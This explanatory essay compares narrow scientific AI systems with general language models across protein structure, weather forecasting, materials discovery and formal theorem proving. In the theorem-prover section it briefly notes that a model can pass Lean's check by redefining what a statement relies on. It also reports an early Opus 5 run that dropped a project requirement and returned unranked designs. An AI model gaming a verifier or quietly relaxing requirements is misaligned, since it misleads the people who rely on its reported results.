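It is less clear how much AlphaFold depended on built-in knowledge of proteins. Jumper and colleagues credit their geometric design with letting the network learn efficiently from limited data. AlphaFold 3, published three years later, lacks much of that design and is more accurate. *SimpleFold* describes a still plainer network, close to a standard transformer (the architecture behind most language models), that uses neither a table of residue pairs nor related sequences. The built-in knowledge may have been mainly a substitute for data and compute. If so, specialised AI depends less on hand-built expertise than AlphaFold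 2 suggested, though it still depends on the archive.

### Borrowed methods

AlphaFold also borrowed heavily from general AI research. The first version, which won the CASP contest in 2018, used a convolutional network, a design developed for recognising images. AlphaFold 2 instead uses attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. Attention controls how much different parts of the input influence each other, and it became prominent in language processing before spreading to images and proteins. Jumper and colleagues also borrowed a training task from the language model BERT, in which the network fills in hidden parts of a sequence. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a technique taken from image generation.

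AlphaFold's developers borrowed published ideas from language research, but they did not use a trained language model. This history only partly supports the objection that selective advancement fails here because AlphaFold would not exist without language research. The ideas dated from 2017 and 2018, when language models were small and could do little by themselves. One of those ideas, attention, may not have been essential everywhere in the network. Jumper and colleagues found that the triangle updates still gave highly accurate structures without attention, although combining the two worked better and other parts of the network kept using attention.

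The borrowing still matters for policy because a general slowdown in AI research might deprive future scientific models of methods that nobody working on proteins would have invented. A technique developed for a harmless scientific model could also improve general ones. Selective advancement is therefore easier for a finished system than for the research behind it.

### Larger protein models

Several newer systems are called "protein language models", a misleading name because most of them are not trained on human language. They treat amino acids as letters and learn to fill in missing ones. Latent Space's *Biohub's Protein World Model* reports that one such series, ESM, also learned about structure and function that it had not been explicitly shown, and that this improved predictably with compute. Broad training thus produces unplanned skills in biology much as it does in text, but those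 skills are limited to biology.

These models can also design proteins. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a fluorescent protein that the model generated, whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known one. Another Biohub model, with 6.2 billion parameters, predicts structures. According to *Biological molecules as language*, it beats AlphaFold 3 when neither model receives related sequences and roughly matches it when both do. Apparently, a model trained on enough proteins can store much of the evolutionary evidence that AlphaFold gets from related sequences.

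Other groups have extended the approach to related tasks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2 in 2025. It predicts both the structure of a complex and how tightly its parts bind, according to IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models*. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome works on DNA.

Most of this work doesn't depend on revenue from chatbots. Epoch AI finds that universities produce the large majority of publicly documented biology models, although companies account for a much larger share of the best-known ones. About one in five models in its collection started from an existing one, most often ESM-2, an earlier member of the ESM series. Developers in this field are evidently under less economic pressure than language-model companies to put every skill into one product.

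### General models that do protein work

General language models have begun to do some of this work too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports several tests on proteins and other biological sequences. In one, the model ranked mutated proteins by how well they would work, and its rankings had a 47.7% correlation with laboratory measurements, compared with 40.0% for the previous Opus model. In another, it wrote new protein sequences to meet given requirements without any tools, and scored 42.5%, up from 32.0%. That score combines how well the designs met the requirements, how new they were and how confidently they were predicted to fold, so it doesn't show that they would work in a laboratory.

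In a third test, Opus 5 had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a virus's shell would assemble properly. The virus is harmless, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy. Without a protein model or task-specific training data, Opus 5 did better than a simple application of ESM-2. That is striking for a model trained mostly on other things, but ESM-2 was a fairly weak baseline, since it dates from 2022 and nobody had adapted it to this virus.

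None of these tests involves predicting a full structure, so they give no evidence that general models have overtaken AlphaFold the way GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT. They do show that protein skills can improve from one general model to the next along with programming and mathematics. Anthropic's report doesn't state how much of the gain came from training on biology.

General models can also build specialised ones. In another test, Opus 5 received RNA sequences with a numerical score for each, and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. It had two hours of tool use and a graphics processor to write and train its own predictor. It scored above the 75th percentile of 57 people a biotechnology company had tested on the same task. Anthropic treats this test as an early warning of the ability to design biological weapons, because the same skill could help to design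 toxins or enhance pathogens.

The finished Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on both of the protein tests above, but an early version did much worse than Mythos 5 at running a protein design project. Anthropic gave the two models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. The early Opus 5 tried twice. One attempt produced 17 unranked designts after dropping the requirement to tell the two proteins apart, and the other produced nothing. Three runs are too few to establish much, but they suggest that one general model can match another from the same company at prediction and still be worse at completing a project.

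AlphaFold can't attempt such a project. Somebody has to choose the target, prepare the inputs and decide what to do with the result. Increasingly, a general model can do this work, and Epoch AI has a separate category for research agents that can call specialised biological tools. An agent that uses AlphaFold has its accuracy and can also plan, program and search the literature. A laboratory that only needs structures can still run AlphaFold on its own, but one that hands the whole project to an agent also gets the general model's other skills.

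## Weather and materials models, and the conditions for narrow success

AlphaFold's success has a parallel in weather forecasting, where neural networks trained only on past weather have beaten the best physical simulations on most measures. A leading forecasting centre now runs one every day. In materials science, similar networks have proposed hundreds of thousands of crystals, but chemists dispute how many are new or useful. Comparing the two fields helps explain when narrow training is enough.

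### How a learned model forecasts the weather

A conventional forecast starts with observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations. A process called data assimilation combines them with a recent forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, including places with no measurements. Meteorologists call this estimate an analysis. A supercomputer then applies the equations of physics to the analysis to predict the weather.

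A learned model replaces only the last of these steps. It trains on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running one assimilation system over decades of observations. The models in this section mostly use ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

The Google DeepMind model that Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe in *GraphCast* takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead:

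X(t + 6) = X(t) + f(X(t), X(t − 6)).

X(t) is the state of the atmosphere at hour t, and f is the neural network, which predicts the change. A state has 227 values for each of about a million points on the globe, such as temperature and wind at different heights. To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own prediction as the current weather and repeats the step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

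GraphCast was trained on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. Training reduced the squared difference between the model's predictions and the reanalysis, at first one step ahead and eventually over 12 steps in a row. The network has 36.7 million parameters, fewer than half as many as AlphaFold 2, and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

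Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physical forecast, on weather from 2018. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). Most of the targets where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in training. GraphCast also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately between 18 hours and nearly five days ahead, although it wasn't trained to do so. An ordinary tracking program can find the cyclones in GraphCast's predicted winds and pressures.

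Squared error rewards hedging. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected error is a weak, blurred storm over both areas. GraphCast's longer forecasts do become blurred, whereas those of HRES stay sharp. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's advantage, Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts by whatever amount most improved their scores. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of the targets.

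GenCast, from the same company, avoids the blurring by producing many possible futures instead of one average. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, describe a diffusion model, the same kind that AlphaFold 3 uses, which generates the weather in 12-hour steps. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, and a set of 50 shows how likely each outcome is. They scored these sets with the continuous ranked probability score, which for a single quantity such as temperature is

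CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E stands for an average, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and y is what happened. Lower is better. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting their real uncertainty. On weather from 2019, GenCast scored significantly better than ENS, ECMWF's physical system for producing sets of forecasts, on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

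There are two reasons to be careful with these percentages. ECMWF made the ENS grid twice as fine in 2023, so GenCast beat an older version. Both teams also left rainfall out of their headline results because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable, although rain is the forecast many people most want.

### From experiment to daily use

ECMWF has since built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS went into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside the physical model. On 1 July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), AIFS is about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems.

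The second version of AIFS, which also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover, went live at ECMWF on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave-height errors are around 10% lower than those of the newest physical model. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) equates a gain of that size with about one extra day of useful forecast. When the second version went live, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of models from elsewhere, including GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora, which researchers can adapt to related tasks such as forecasting air pollution.

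*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduces a newer model called FGN and uses GenCast as the benchmark. It tests both models under operational conditions, which are closer to how a weather service would use them than tests on reanalysis data.

These systems still depend on physical models. The physical model helped create the reanalysis they learned from, and for AIFS it also supplies the starting analysis for each forecast. When ECMWF upgraded the physical model in 2026, the first version of AIFS got worse, and its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% when it started from the new analyses. Clare and colleagues fixed most of the problem by training the second version on several months of the new data. Forecasts remained slightly worse in the Arctic, probably because those months included little winter sea ice.

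*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) presents ECMWF's work on forecasting directly from observations. If this works well enough, daily forecasting could do without the physical model, but it would still need satellites and weather stations.

Learned weather models need measurements and physics that meteorologists built up over decades, but they don't need general AI skills. A developer can therefore advance weather prediction without advancing programming, persuasion or hacking, as the AlphaFold team did with protein structure prediction.

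### What GNoME means by a stable crystal

GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, searches for new inorganic crystals, a class of solids that includes many battery materials and semiconductors. Chemists can calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), a method based on quantum physics, but it is too slow to use on every candidate. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to estimate the energy quickly. They generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the network to pick the promising ones. They checked these with DFT and added the results to the training data.

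After six rounds, density functional theory (DFT) calculations confirmed that more than 80% of the materials the network picked were stable, up from less than 6% at the start. Unlike weather researchers, who can't produce more past data on demand, materials researchers can calculate new training examples for as long as someone pays for the computing time.

"Stable" has a technical meaning here. A crystal is stable if its energy is lower than that of any mixture of other substances containing the same elements in the same proportions:

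ΔE = E(crystal) − min Σ wᵢEᵢ < 0.

All energies are per atom. The Eᵢ are the energies of the competing substances, the weights wᵢ are the shares of atoms in each, and the minimum is over all mixtures with the right overall composition. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest achievable energies form a boundary called the convex hull.

Suppose elements A and B have zero energy by themselves, and the only known compound, AB, has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts per atom. Someone proposes A₃B, with an energy of −0.25. Putting half the atoms into AB and leaving the rest as pure A would give −0.20. A₃B is lower, so it is stable. Then someone finds A₂B, at −0.36. Putting three quarters of the atoms into A₂B and leaving the rest as pure A gives −0.27, so A₃B is no longer stable, even though its own energy hasn't changed.

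This is why GNoME has two main numbers. It found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. But many of them compete with one another, and only 381,000 remained on the hull after Merchant and colleagues added them all. Earlier work had found about 48,000 stable crystals, so they described the result as an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals in the laboratory. That is good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but we can infer little from it about the rest, most of which nobody had tried to make.

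### Novelty and usefulness

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined GNoME's results as experimental chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the database of stable structures and for each one found a known crystal with essentially the same structure. Ten is a small sample, but they found the same problems among 250 entries in a separate GNoME collection.

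Their most important objection concerns disorder. Some elements are so similar that they can replace each other in a crystal, and they usually end up scattered at random over the same positions. DFT calculations of this kind must give each atom a definite position, so they produce an ordered arrangement that looks like a new crystal. A chemist who tried to make it would probably get a random mixture with a known structure.

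The calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero, so they leave out the stability that random mixing adds at higher temperatures. When two elements mix at random in equal amounts over a set of positions, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C, a typical temperature for making such compounds, the drop is about 0.076 electronvolts. Keeping nearly identical elements in separate positions lowers the energy very little, so the random arrangement tends to be more stable.

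Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of this across the whole database. Its four most common types of symmetry account for about a third of the entries, and all four are low-symmetry types that are rare among crystals people have made. Roughly 42,000 of the 384,870 entries, or 11%, also contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which rules out most practical uses.

Cheetham and Seshadri also object to the word "materials". In their field, a compound becomes a material when someone shows that it does something useful, and they argue that GNoME produced only a list of proposed compounds. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for judging the system. Merchant and colleagues screened their results for possible uses and identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that the examples they saw contain elements that would break down too easily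 in a battery, but they accept that the overall compositions are believable and that the approach is sound.

### The A-Lab dispute

A linked project tried to make predicted compounds automatically. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and then measure the products with X-rays. One set of models proposes recipes based on published ones, another interprets the X-ray patterns, and an algorithm suggests a new recipe when one fails. The team originally reported that the lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days.

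Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had made no new compounds. They found errors in the analysis of all but one of the samples the lab had classed as full successes. In half of them, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly. In two thirds, there was no evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a disordered version of the compound was already known. Five of the supposedly new compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

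The A-Lab team responded with a correction, which Helix, a Northwestern University publication, dates to January 2026. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. In the corrected paper, they claim 36 successes out of 57 targets, with four more inconclusive.

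The correction drops the claim of discovery but defends the claim that the robots made their intended targets. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about what counts as success. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would call many of those products known compounds. The A-Lab did show that a machine can carry out this kind of chemistry with little help, which is useful even if the products were already known.

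The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. All the targets were stable or nearly stable by calculation, but their degree of calculated stability did not clearly predict which ones the lab could make.

The same problem has come up with Microsoft's MatterGen, a newer kind of system, published in 2025, that generates crystals directly instead of filtering a list of candidates. As a demonstration, researchers made one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, but the tantalum and chromium atoms came out disordered. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the compound was already in MatterGen's training data. If so, the experiment did not show that MatterGen can discover new compounds.

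### Four conditions for narrow success

Weather models and AlphaFold succeeded more clearly than the materials models, which suggests that narrow training needs four conditions to work well. The field must have plentiful, structured data, and the task must have a fixed kind of input and output. There must also be a score that people trust and that takes little computation, and the answer must be useful without much further judgement.

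| Condition | Weather | Protein structure | New crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, structured data | Decades of reanalysis | A large archive of solved structures | Yes, and DFT can produce more |
| Fixed input and output | Past weather in, future weather out | Sequence in, shape out | Crystal in, energy out |
| Cheap and trusted score | Comparison with the weather that follows | Comparison with experiments | Cheap, but trusted only for energy |
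| Useful without further judgement | Largely | Largely | No, since someone must make and test the crystal |

GNoME was trained to predict DFT energies and did so very well. But people wanted new and useful materials, and a low calculated energy is only a rough guide to those. When a score stands in for the real goal, a model can improve its score without getting much closer to the goal. This also happens in weather forecasting, though to a lesser degree. Clare and colleagues made the large-scale circulation of air more realistic in the second version of AIFS, but the standard accuracy scores did not improve as a result.

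The condition about judgement needs explaining because someone still has to decide how to act on a forecast. The user can often do this with a simple rule. Price and colleagues use the example of preparing for a heatwave. If preparation costs C and an unprepared city would lose L, the city should prepare when the probability of a heatwave is above C/L. If preparation costs one twentieth of the loss, the city should prepare at any probability above 5%. The model only has to supply the probability, because the user already knows C and L.

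These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are only a rough guide. They don't all need to hold perfectly, as the rainfall data in ERA5 show. But if a field clearly fails one, a developer will probably need people or a general model to fill the gap, and even a general model can't supply a trusted score where none exists.

### Three harder cases

Parts of drug development meet the conditions. Predicting how a molecule binds to a protein has a fixed input and output, and a laboratory can check the answer fairly quickly. But the goal is a medicine that is safe and works in people, and the only trusted measure of that is a clinical trial, which is slow and expensive, so data on how drugs behave in people are scarce. Strong binding is only a stand-in for the goal, as low energy is for crystals, because a molecule that binds well may still be toxic or never reach the right part of the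 body. Deciding whether a drug is safe enough also takes judgement, since doctors accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill.

Narrow models can therefore speed up some steps without speeding up the whole process in proportion. If finding a molecule takes four years and testing it takes eight, a model that found molecules instantly would cut the total from 12 years to eight. The model would help more if it also chose molecules less likely to fail in trials, but that is the part with the least data.

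Long-range policy forecasting fails nearly all the conditions. Suppose a government wants to know how a change to its pension system will affect the country in 20 years. Few countries have made a similar change in similar circumstances, and there is no fixed list of inputs for a model. The forecast can be scored reliably, but only after 20 years. An evaluator also needs roughly 80 independent outcomes to tell whether events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% or 80% of the time. A weather service can quickly collect that many from cities far apart.

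Even after 20 years, the evaluator would see only what happened under the policy the government chose, not what would have happened otherwise. Unlike the weather, governments also react to forecasts. A narrow model could still be useful for parts of the problem that have plenty of data, such as predicting how many people will reach retirement age.

Moral reasoning fails the conditions for narrow success mainly because it has no trusted score. Text about right and wrong is plentiful, and a developer could easily train a narrow model to predict what most people would say about a given case, using surveys to score it. But that score would measure agreement with public opinion, and in a society where most people accepted slavery, a model could score well by approving of it. Philosophers disagree about which moral answers are correct, and some doubt that any are, so there is no archive of solved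 cases like the one AlphaFold learned from.

Moral reasoning also fails the other conditions. A large part of moral reasoning is working out which facts about a situation matter, so nobody can fix the inputs in advance. A person who receives a moral verdict still has to judge whether the reasons behind it are good, which takes the same skill the model was supposed to provide.

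## Formal theorem provers and their reliance on general language models

Formal mathematics, unlike moral reasoning, has a score that almost everyone trusts, because a computer can check each step of a proof. If narrow training works well anywhere, it should work here. Specialised systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. But since then, most strong provers have started from general language models, and general models that can use proof-checking software have overtaken at least some of the specialised ones.

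### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs in a formal language. AI researchers mostly use Lean, which, as *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) explains, is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Here is a theorem and its proof in Lean:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : Q → R) : P → R :=
  fun p => h₂ (h₁ p)
```

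The first line states that if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R. The second line proves it with a tiny program that takes a proof p of P, uses h₁ to turn it into a proof of Q, and uses h₂ to turn that into a proof of R. If someone wrote h₁ (h₂ p), Lean would reject it, because h₂ needs a proof of Q and p is a proof of P. For longer proofs, people usually write tactics, which are commands that simplify the current goal or split it into smaller ones.

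Lean's kernel, a small program, makes the final check on each proof. A developer can therefore have a model attempt millions of proofs and train it on the ones the kernel accepts, without paying anyone to grade them. This is a clear example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a careless translation of a claim about subtraction can be false or trivially true. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean from Google DeepMind and several universities, reports that contributors have fixed 291 mistranslations. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that didn't match the intended mathematics, though only three of those made the problem weaker. A model can also pass the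 kernel's check without proving the intended statement, by redefining something the statement relies on. Evaluators run extra software to catch this.

### Geometry without human examples

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, relies the least on general models. It works only on Euclidean geometry and combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules to derive whatever follows from a figure. As *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the language model suggests useful additions to the figure, such as an extra point, and the engine derives the remaining steps.

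The training data contained no human proofs. The developers generated random figures, had the engine derive facts about them, and worked backwards to find which constructions each fact depended on. They then trained the language model from scratch on these examples.

AlphaGeometry 2 improved greatly on AlphaGeometry while remaining narrow. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that it could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for AlphaGeometry. Its language model is based on Gemini, the company's general model. But the developers trained it from scratch on about ten times as much synthetic data as they used for AlphaGeometry, so the model apparently has Gemini's design without Gemini's knowledge. They also made the symbolic engine about 100 times faster.

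This kind of geometry suits narrow training unusually well because one engine can produce an endless supply of problems with their solutions. Researchers have no comparable engine for most of mathematics.

### GPT-f and the value of pretraining

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) measured how much general pretraining helps a prover. Their system, OpenAI's GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof assistant in which every step applies an earlier theorem. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for instance, GPT-f might use the theorem that A = C follows from A = B and B = C. It would then have to supply a suitable B, such as 4 + 1. There are infinitely many choices for B, and no simple procedure finds a useful one, so Polu and Sutskever had a language model propose one.

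For each goal, the model proposed 32 steps, and a checker discarded the invalid ones. The search then continued from the open goal reached by the steps to which the model assigned the highest probability. Each attempt expanded up to 128 goals, and each theorem got four attempts. The table shows the percentage of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each model proved. The models had different pretraining, but all of them then trained on proofs from the Metamath library.

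| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 31.6 |
| Web text | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Web text, then code | 33.6 | 41.6 |
| Web text, then mathematics and code | 34.8 | 42.6 |

Pretraining on ordinary web text raised the larger model's score by eight points, even though very little of that text resembles Metamath. Polu and Sutskever think pretraining produces internal features that are useful for formal reasoning. They acknowledge that many of these features may concern only syntax, but the mathematical mixture's advantage over code alone suggests to them that some capture more than syntax. That advantage is about ten theorems in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

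Pretraining helped, but even the smaller model beat the previous record of 21% without it. The Metamath library also contained only about 38,000 proofs, and pretraining tends to help most when data on the target task are scarce, as Hernandez and colleagues found for Python.

The checker gave GPT-f two further ways to improve. First, Polu and Sutskever added the model's own successful proofs to its training data. They also trained it to estimate f(g), the probability that it could prove a goal g. Because a step can leave several subgoals that all need proofs, the search ranked them by the product

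V = f(g₁) · f(g₂) · … · f(gₙ).

Two subgoals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 would get a value of 0.45. Two rounds of this training raised the score from 42.6% to 47.2%. Searching more, mostly by increasing the attempts per theorem from four to 32, then raised it to 56.5%.

Pretraining accounted for about 11 of the 25 points between the model without pretraining and the best result, learning from its own proofs for about five, and extra search for about nine. These shares might have been different if the researchers had made the changes in another order. They never tried the extra training and search on the model without pretraining, which might have closed some of the gap. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues later used a better search method to prove 65.4% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems.

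### AlphaProof used a general model to find its problems

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean and covers mathematics more broadly than AlphaGeometry. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, reports that its network has about 3 billion parameters. The developers pretrained it on 300 billion tokens, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as code and mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on 300,000 examples that paired the state of a proof with a suitable next tactic. This pretraining was much broader than AlphaGeometry's but much narrower than a chat model's.

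The network suggests tactics and estimates how promising each position is. A tree search explores these tactics, much as AlphaZero, the company's program for Go and chess, explores moves. If a tactic splits a goal into two, the search has to prove both.

A Go program can generate its own training games by playing against itself, but a prover needs problems. People had written few in Lean, so AlphaProof's developers fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements. The translations didn't all have to be faithful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and the kernel could check either result.

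*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, including the hardest. For a difficult problem, the system generated millions of variants and trained on them before returning to the original. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

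People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, but Gemini supplied candidate answers. Problems that ask contestants to "find all" numbers or functions of some kind need an answer before anyone can prove it. According to a passage from the AlphaProof paper, quoted by a reader in Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model generated hundreds of candidates with the help of Python, and the right answer was among them every time. All three problems that AlphaProof solved were of this kind, so its result depended partly on a general model, though it produced the proofs itself.

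### Provers built on general models

Most later developers have started from a language model that already had broad training. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on a language model for mathematics, which it had made from a coding model. For the next version, it used its general model DeepSeek-V3 to break hard theorems into smaller ones that a prover could finish.

Goedel-Prover, in turn, started from the base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Language models trained to translate problems into Lean produced 1.64 million statements for a series of provers to work on. Each prover proved some statements that its predecessors couldn't, and those proofs became training data for the next. The series eventually proved more than 800,000 statements. Supervised fine-tuning on these proofs, without reinforcement learning, produced a prover that solved 57.6% of miniF2F, a set of mostly school competition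 problems, with up to 32 attempts per problem. The best systems now solve over 99% of miniF2F.

Two other provers combine language models with Lean in more elaborate ways. ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes a proof, revises it using Lean's error messages, and keeps the lemmas (intermediate results) it has already proved. Harmonic's Aristotle combines a search for Lean proofs, a system that drafts lemmas in ordinary language, and a separate geometry solver. Both reached the equivalent of a gold medal at the 2025 IMO.

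A developer may need to add very little to a general model to turn it into a theorem prover. *Pythagoras Prover 32B* was built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models using only LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This suggests that the base models already had much of what a prover needs, but it doesn't show that a prover has to start from a general model.

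### Have general models overtaken specialised provers?

In July, Asher (2025) observed on a forum for Lean users that research groups had previously generated large amounts of Lean data and searched over proofs in the style of AlphaZero, but were now teaching language models to write Lean. Results since then mostly favour the newer approach.

*Formal Conjectures* provides the most direct comparison, testing several systems on the same 100 statements. Half were research problems that had already been solved, and half were simpler items such as textbook results. A system succeeded if Lean's kernel accepted its proof. In the version with tools, a general model could run Lean on a draft, read the errors and try again.

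| System | Type | Proved in one try without tools (%) | Proved with tools or search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 38.6 | 68.0 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | General | 26.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General | 27.7 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 22.2 | – |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro combined with AlphaProof | – | 66.0 |
| AlphaProof | Specialised | – | 48.7 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Specialised | – | 38.0 |

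The three general models with tools scored 10 to 19 points higher than AlphaProof. AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini sketches a proof and passes parts of it to AlphaProof, did about as well as Opus 5. AlphaProof's own contribution to that result could be fairly small, even though Gemini scored only 22% by itself, because Gemini didn't have Lean tools in that test. Tools alone raised the other general models' scores by 29 to 36 points.

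This comparison shows which systems are best today, but not whether broad training is the better use of a budget. The AlphaProof version tested was only slightly better than the 2024 one, and it ran without the problem-specific training it had used at the IMO. The general models were newer and almost certainly much larger, and the agents could cost up to $100 per problem. The general models' training data may also have included existing proofs of some of the statements.

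General coding agents have done well in other tests too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several provers on 183 statements about program correctness. Aristotle proved 132, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, proved 136 with some add-ons for Lean. Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives Claude Code better library search and other aids, proved 159. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5. Coding agents can also handle large projects. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that a group of them ported a verified C compiler (one with a proof that it translates C code correctly) to Lean in six weeks.

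Specialised software still helps weaker models and saves money. *RAIN* (2026) presents a system for Rocq, another proof assistant. With two cheaper language models, it proved more theorems than general coding agents did with the same models. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex agent did slightly better than RAIN but cost more to run. Mistral AI reports that its Leanstral 1.5 solved seven more Putnam problems than Seed-Prover 1.5, at about $4 per problem compared with an estimated $300 or more for Seed-Prover.

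General models overtook AlphaProof at the IMO without using Lean. OpenAI's experimental model wrote its 2025 solutions in ordinary language and had no tools. An OpenAI researcher said that it had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former medallists graded the solutions for OpenAI, while Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification. Lean's perfect checking was evidently not enough to keep the narrow systems ahead. Models can learn from far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean, and this seems to have mattered more than certainty about each step.

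### General models on unsolved problems

General models have since moved from competitions to research, where Lean matters for a different reason. Unsolved problems have no answer key, and experts may need months to check a long argument.

Some early results were modest. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes them as low-hanging fruit. One, Erdős Problem 397, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

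A stronger result came in May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, checked and simplified the proof.

In August, OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of its general model Astra. OpenAI said, in a statement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at an earlier model's prices. The same model then formalised the results. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

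In September, OpenAI claimed to have proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This would establish two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a famous prize problem. The Lean proof uses the statement that *Formal Conjectures* had already published, with minor changes such as notation, so OpenAI could not have made the problem easier by writing a weaker version of it. Anyone with the files can rerun Lean's check of the proof.

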